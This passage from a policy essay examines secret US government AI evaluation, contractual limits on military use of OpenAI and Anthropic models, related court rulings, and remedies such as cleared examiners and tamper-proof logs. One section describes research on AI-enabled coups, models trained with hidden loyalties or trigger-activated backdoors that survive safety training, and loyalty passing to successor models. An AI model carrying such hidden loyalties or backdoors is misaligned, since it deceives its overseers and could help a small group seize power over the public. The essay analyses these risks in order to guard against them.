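Conner also warns that a president could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democrats. He presents this as a hypothetical, and there is no public evidence that officials have done anything like it, but outsiders would probably not find out if they had.

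Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued for the records. In September the government released 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", as Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, put it. The two sides then agreed on a narrower list of documents. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes them from the official index:

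- The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July.
- Another 28 records, mostly emails to AI companies, name the trusted partners cleared to use a model before release. The earliest is dated 25 June, so officials were approving partners more than a month before they finished the framework.
- The only record that the government offered on its legal authority is a draft of an executive order from May.

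The government said it withheld the records because disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security", because the partners' names came from companies' confidential customer lists, and because some records contained legal advice and internal discussion. Hickok accepts another reason for classifying the tests themselves, which is that an adversary who read them could work out which attacks the government can detect.

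These are good reasons to hide test questions and probably customers' names. They are much weaker reasons to hide a deadline, how to appeal or the general kinds of model covered, none of which would help a hacker. The government said it could not separate out any part that could be released, and no court is known to have ruled on that claim.

### Limits on military use

An AI company can forbid certain military uses in a contract, but somebody has to check that the military obeys. OpenAI says it can check this itself. In February 2026 it agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, and it published some of the terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The agreement forbids using the models for mass surveillance of Americans, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions. The models run only in data centres, not on drones or other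 devices. OpenAI operates its own filters, which it says will let it "independently verify" that the military keeps to the limits, and OpenAI staff with security clearances work alongside the users. If the Pentagon breaks the terms, OpenAI can end the contract.

The published clauses are looser than that summary. The Pentagon may use the models for "all lawful purposes". The ban on directing autonomous weapons applies only where law or department policy requires human control, and that policy regulates such weapons but does not prohibit them. A clause added on 2 March forbids only intentional domestic surveillance, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. Even if a model is kept off drones, officers can still use it to suggest targets, as they reportedly did with Claude in Iran.

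OpenAI's cleared employees might well notice a violation, but they, like a cleared director, probably could not tell the public or most of the company. If OpenAI then cancelled the contract, outsiders might never learn why. The company would also be policing a customer whose money and goodwill it wants.

Anthropic could check even less. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans as purely contractual. Once Claude is on a military network, Anthropic can't read users' requests, change the model or turn it off. The military version of Claude gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores.

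Anthropic's lack of access to the model the military uses helped it in court. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, partly on the theory that it might disable or alter its model in the middle of a war, and Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that it could. But the lack of access also means that Anthropic can't tell whether the military is breaking the company's rules.

A company that can lose its government business for asking how its product is used will probably stop asking. The Pentagon official Emil Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software supplier, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Michael listed this among the reasons for treating Anthropic as a threat, although its head, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

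The Pentagon argues that a supplier should not decide how a country fights. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the decision belonged to the president and the public, "not unelected tech executives". Michael said that Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if officials called to ask in real time, which would be hard in combat. Amodei answered that Anthropic had never tried to block particular operations and that Claude was not reliable enough for the forbidden uses. The developer probably knows more than the Pentagon about when its model fails, but that doesn't make it the right body to decide which lawful operations go ahead.

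The courts have divided over the punishment. In August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under another law. The majority found sufficient grounds for the Pentagon's security concern, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, according to Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026).

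Lin could reach her decision because the two sides' emails and the Pentagon's four-page justification were in the court record. In a dispute over what soldiers did with a model on a secret network, the government could claim the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of court. Judges may also be reluctant to interfere in wartime. In April the appeals court had refused to suspend the Pentagon's action, citing the danger of judges managing the department's AI supply "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

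### Secret AI and the seizure of power

Some researchers fear much worse abuses than a broken contract. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could help a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. A coup has always needed soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and many of them may refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove this obstacle.

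The danger could come from a head of state who has military AI systems built to obey him instead of the law, or from a developer who trains a hidden loyalty into a model that the government later adopts. Models that help build their successors might pass that loyalty on. The danger could also come from a few leaders having sole use of systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and weapons design.

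Secrecy would make all of this easier, because outsiders could not examine the models for hidden loyalties or know what the leaders' systems could do. Under strict compartmentalisation, an engineer might add part of a hidden instruction without understanding its purpose. In 2024 Anthropic researchers showed that hidden behaviour is possible by training models to misbehave when a particular trigger appeared. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

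No AI system has yet replaced the people a coup would need, so the argument is still a forecast. It depends on future systems being able to run much of an army or a government with little human help. But safeguards would have to be in place before such systems existed, because a group that already controlled them could refuse to accept any.

Supporters of government control answer that leaving such systems to companies would be more dangerous. Aschenbrenner argues that private executives should not have this much power, and that a government at least has a constitution, courts and a chain of command. Voters can't remove a chief executive, and directors may struggle to do so. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

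A secret government project may answer to no more people than a company does, even though the government as a whole answers to more. If only eight members of Congress and a few officials know about the project, it has hardly more overseers than a company's board has members, and employees who expose it could go to prison. The government also acts as an outside check on a private company. When the government runs the project itself, the officials who should investigate an abuse may work for the people who committed it.

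This is a reason not to give either of them sole control. Davidson and colleagues want several independent bodies to have access to the most capable systems, public rules to state clearly how leaders may use them, and outside experts to check models for hidden loyalties. A project could meet most of these conditions while keeping its model weights secret, but not if the existence of its best models were secret too.

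### Making secret work answerable

The most useful remedy would be independent examiners with security clearances. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal agency, did this kind of work in 2014, when it reviewed the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records and reported publicly that it could find no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection the next year. But such bodies are fragile. In January 2025 Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it with too few members to start new work.

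Examiners for AI would need fixed terms, enough technical staff and the right to publish a conclusion, even if they had to leave out the evidence. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports suggest that outsiders can examine company secrets and publish a conclusion without revealing them. On classified networks, examiners could read the risk scores that Claude records and the alerts from OpenAI's filters, then report whether the Pentagon was keeping to its contracts. Anthropic could then learn whether its limits had held, without seeing any military plans.

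Redacted reports would let more people use the results. SB 53 already has a workable rule for companies. They may cut national security details from their safety documents, but they must describe what they removed and why, as far as they can, and keep the full version for five years. For the government's testing system, Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the hacking tests classified while publishing a simple measure of computing power or ability. A developer could then tell whether to expect a review. But the agency that holds the secrets shouldn't have the final say on what to cut, since the government has already judged all 60 pages about its framework too sensitive to release.

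Delayed publication works best for secrets that soon stop being sensitive. Security researchers often give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it publicly. The Pentagon could likewise disclose a fault in a secret AI system after repairing it or retiring the model. The delay has to be short enough for someone to act on the information. Loether obtained the Air Force's accident report 52 years after the crash, too late to hold anyone responsible. Before a fault is made public, Congress could be told about it in private. The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders after it receives a report of a serious AI incident.

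Expiry dates would help with restrictions on companies and their staff. When the FBI demands customers' records from a company, it can order the company not to reveal the demand, but since 2015 it has had to review such orders after three years or when the investigation ends. Three years would be too long for AI models, which companies replace within months. Conner accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants the government to disclose the restriction, and judges and Congress to be able to overturn it. A restriction could lapse after 30 days unless a judge had seen the evidence and extended it.

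All these remedies depend on records. If a military network doesn't log users' prompts and the model's responses, even an examiner with every clearance could not tell whether anyone had broken the rules. Companies could agree to supply a model for classified work only if the network keeps complete logs that users can't alter.
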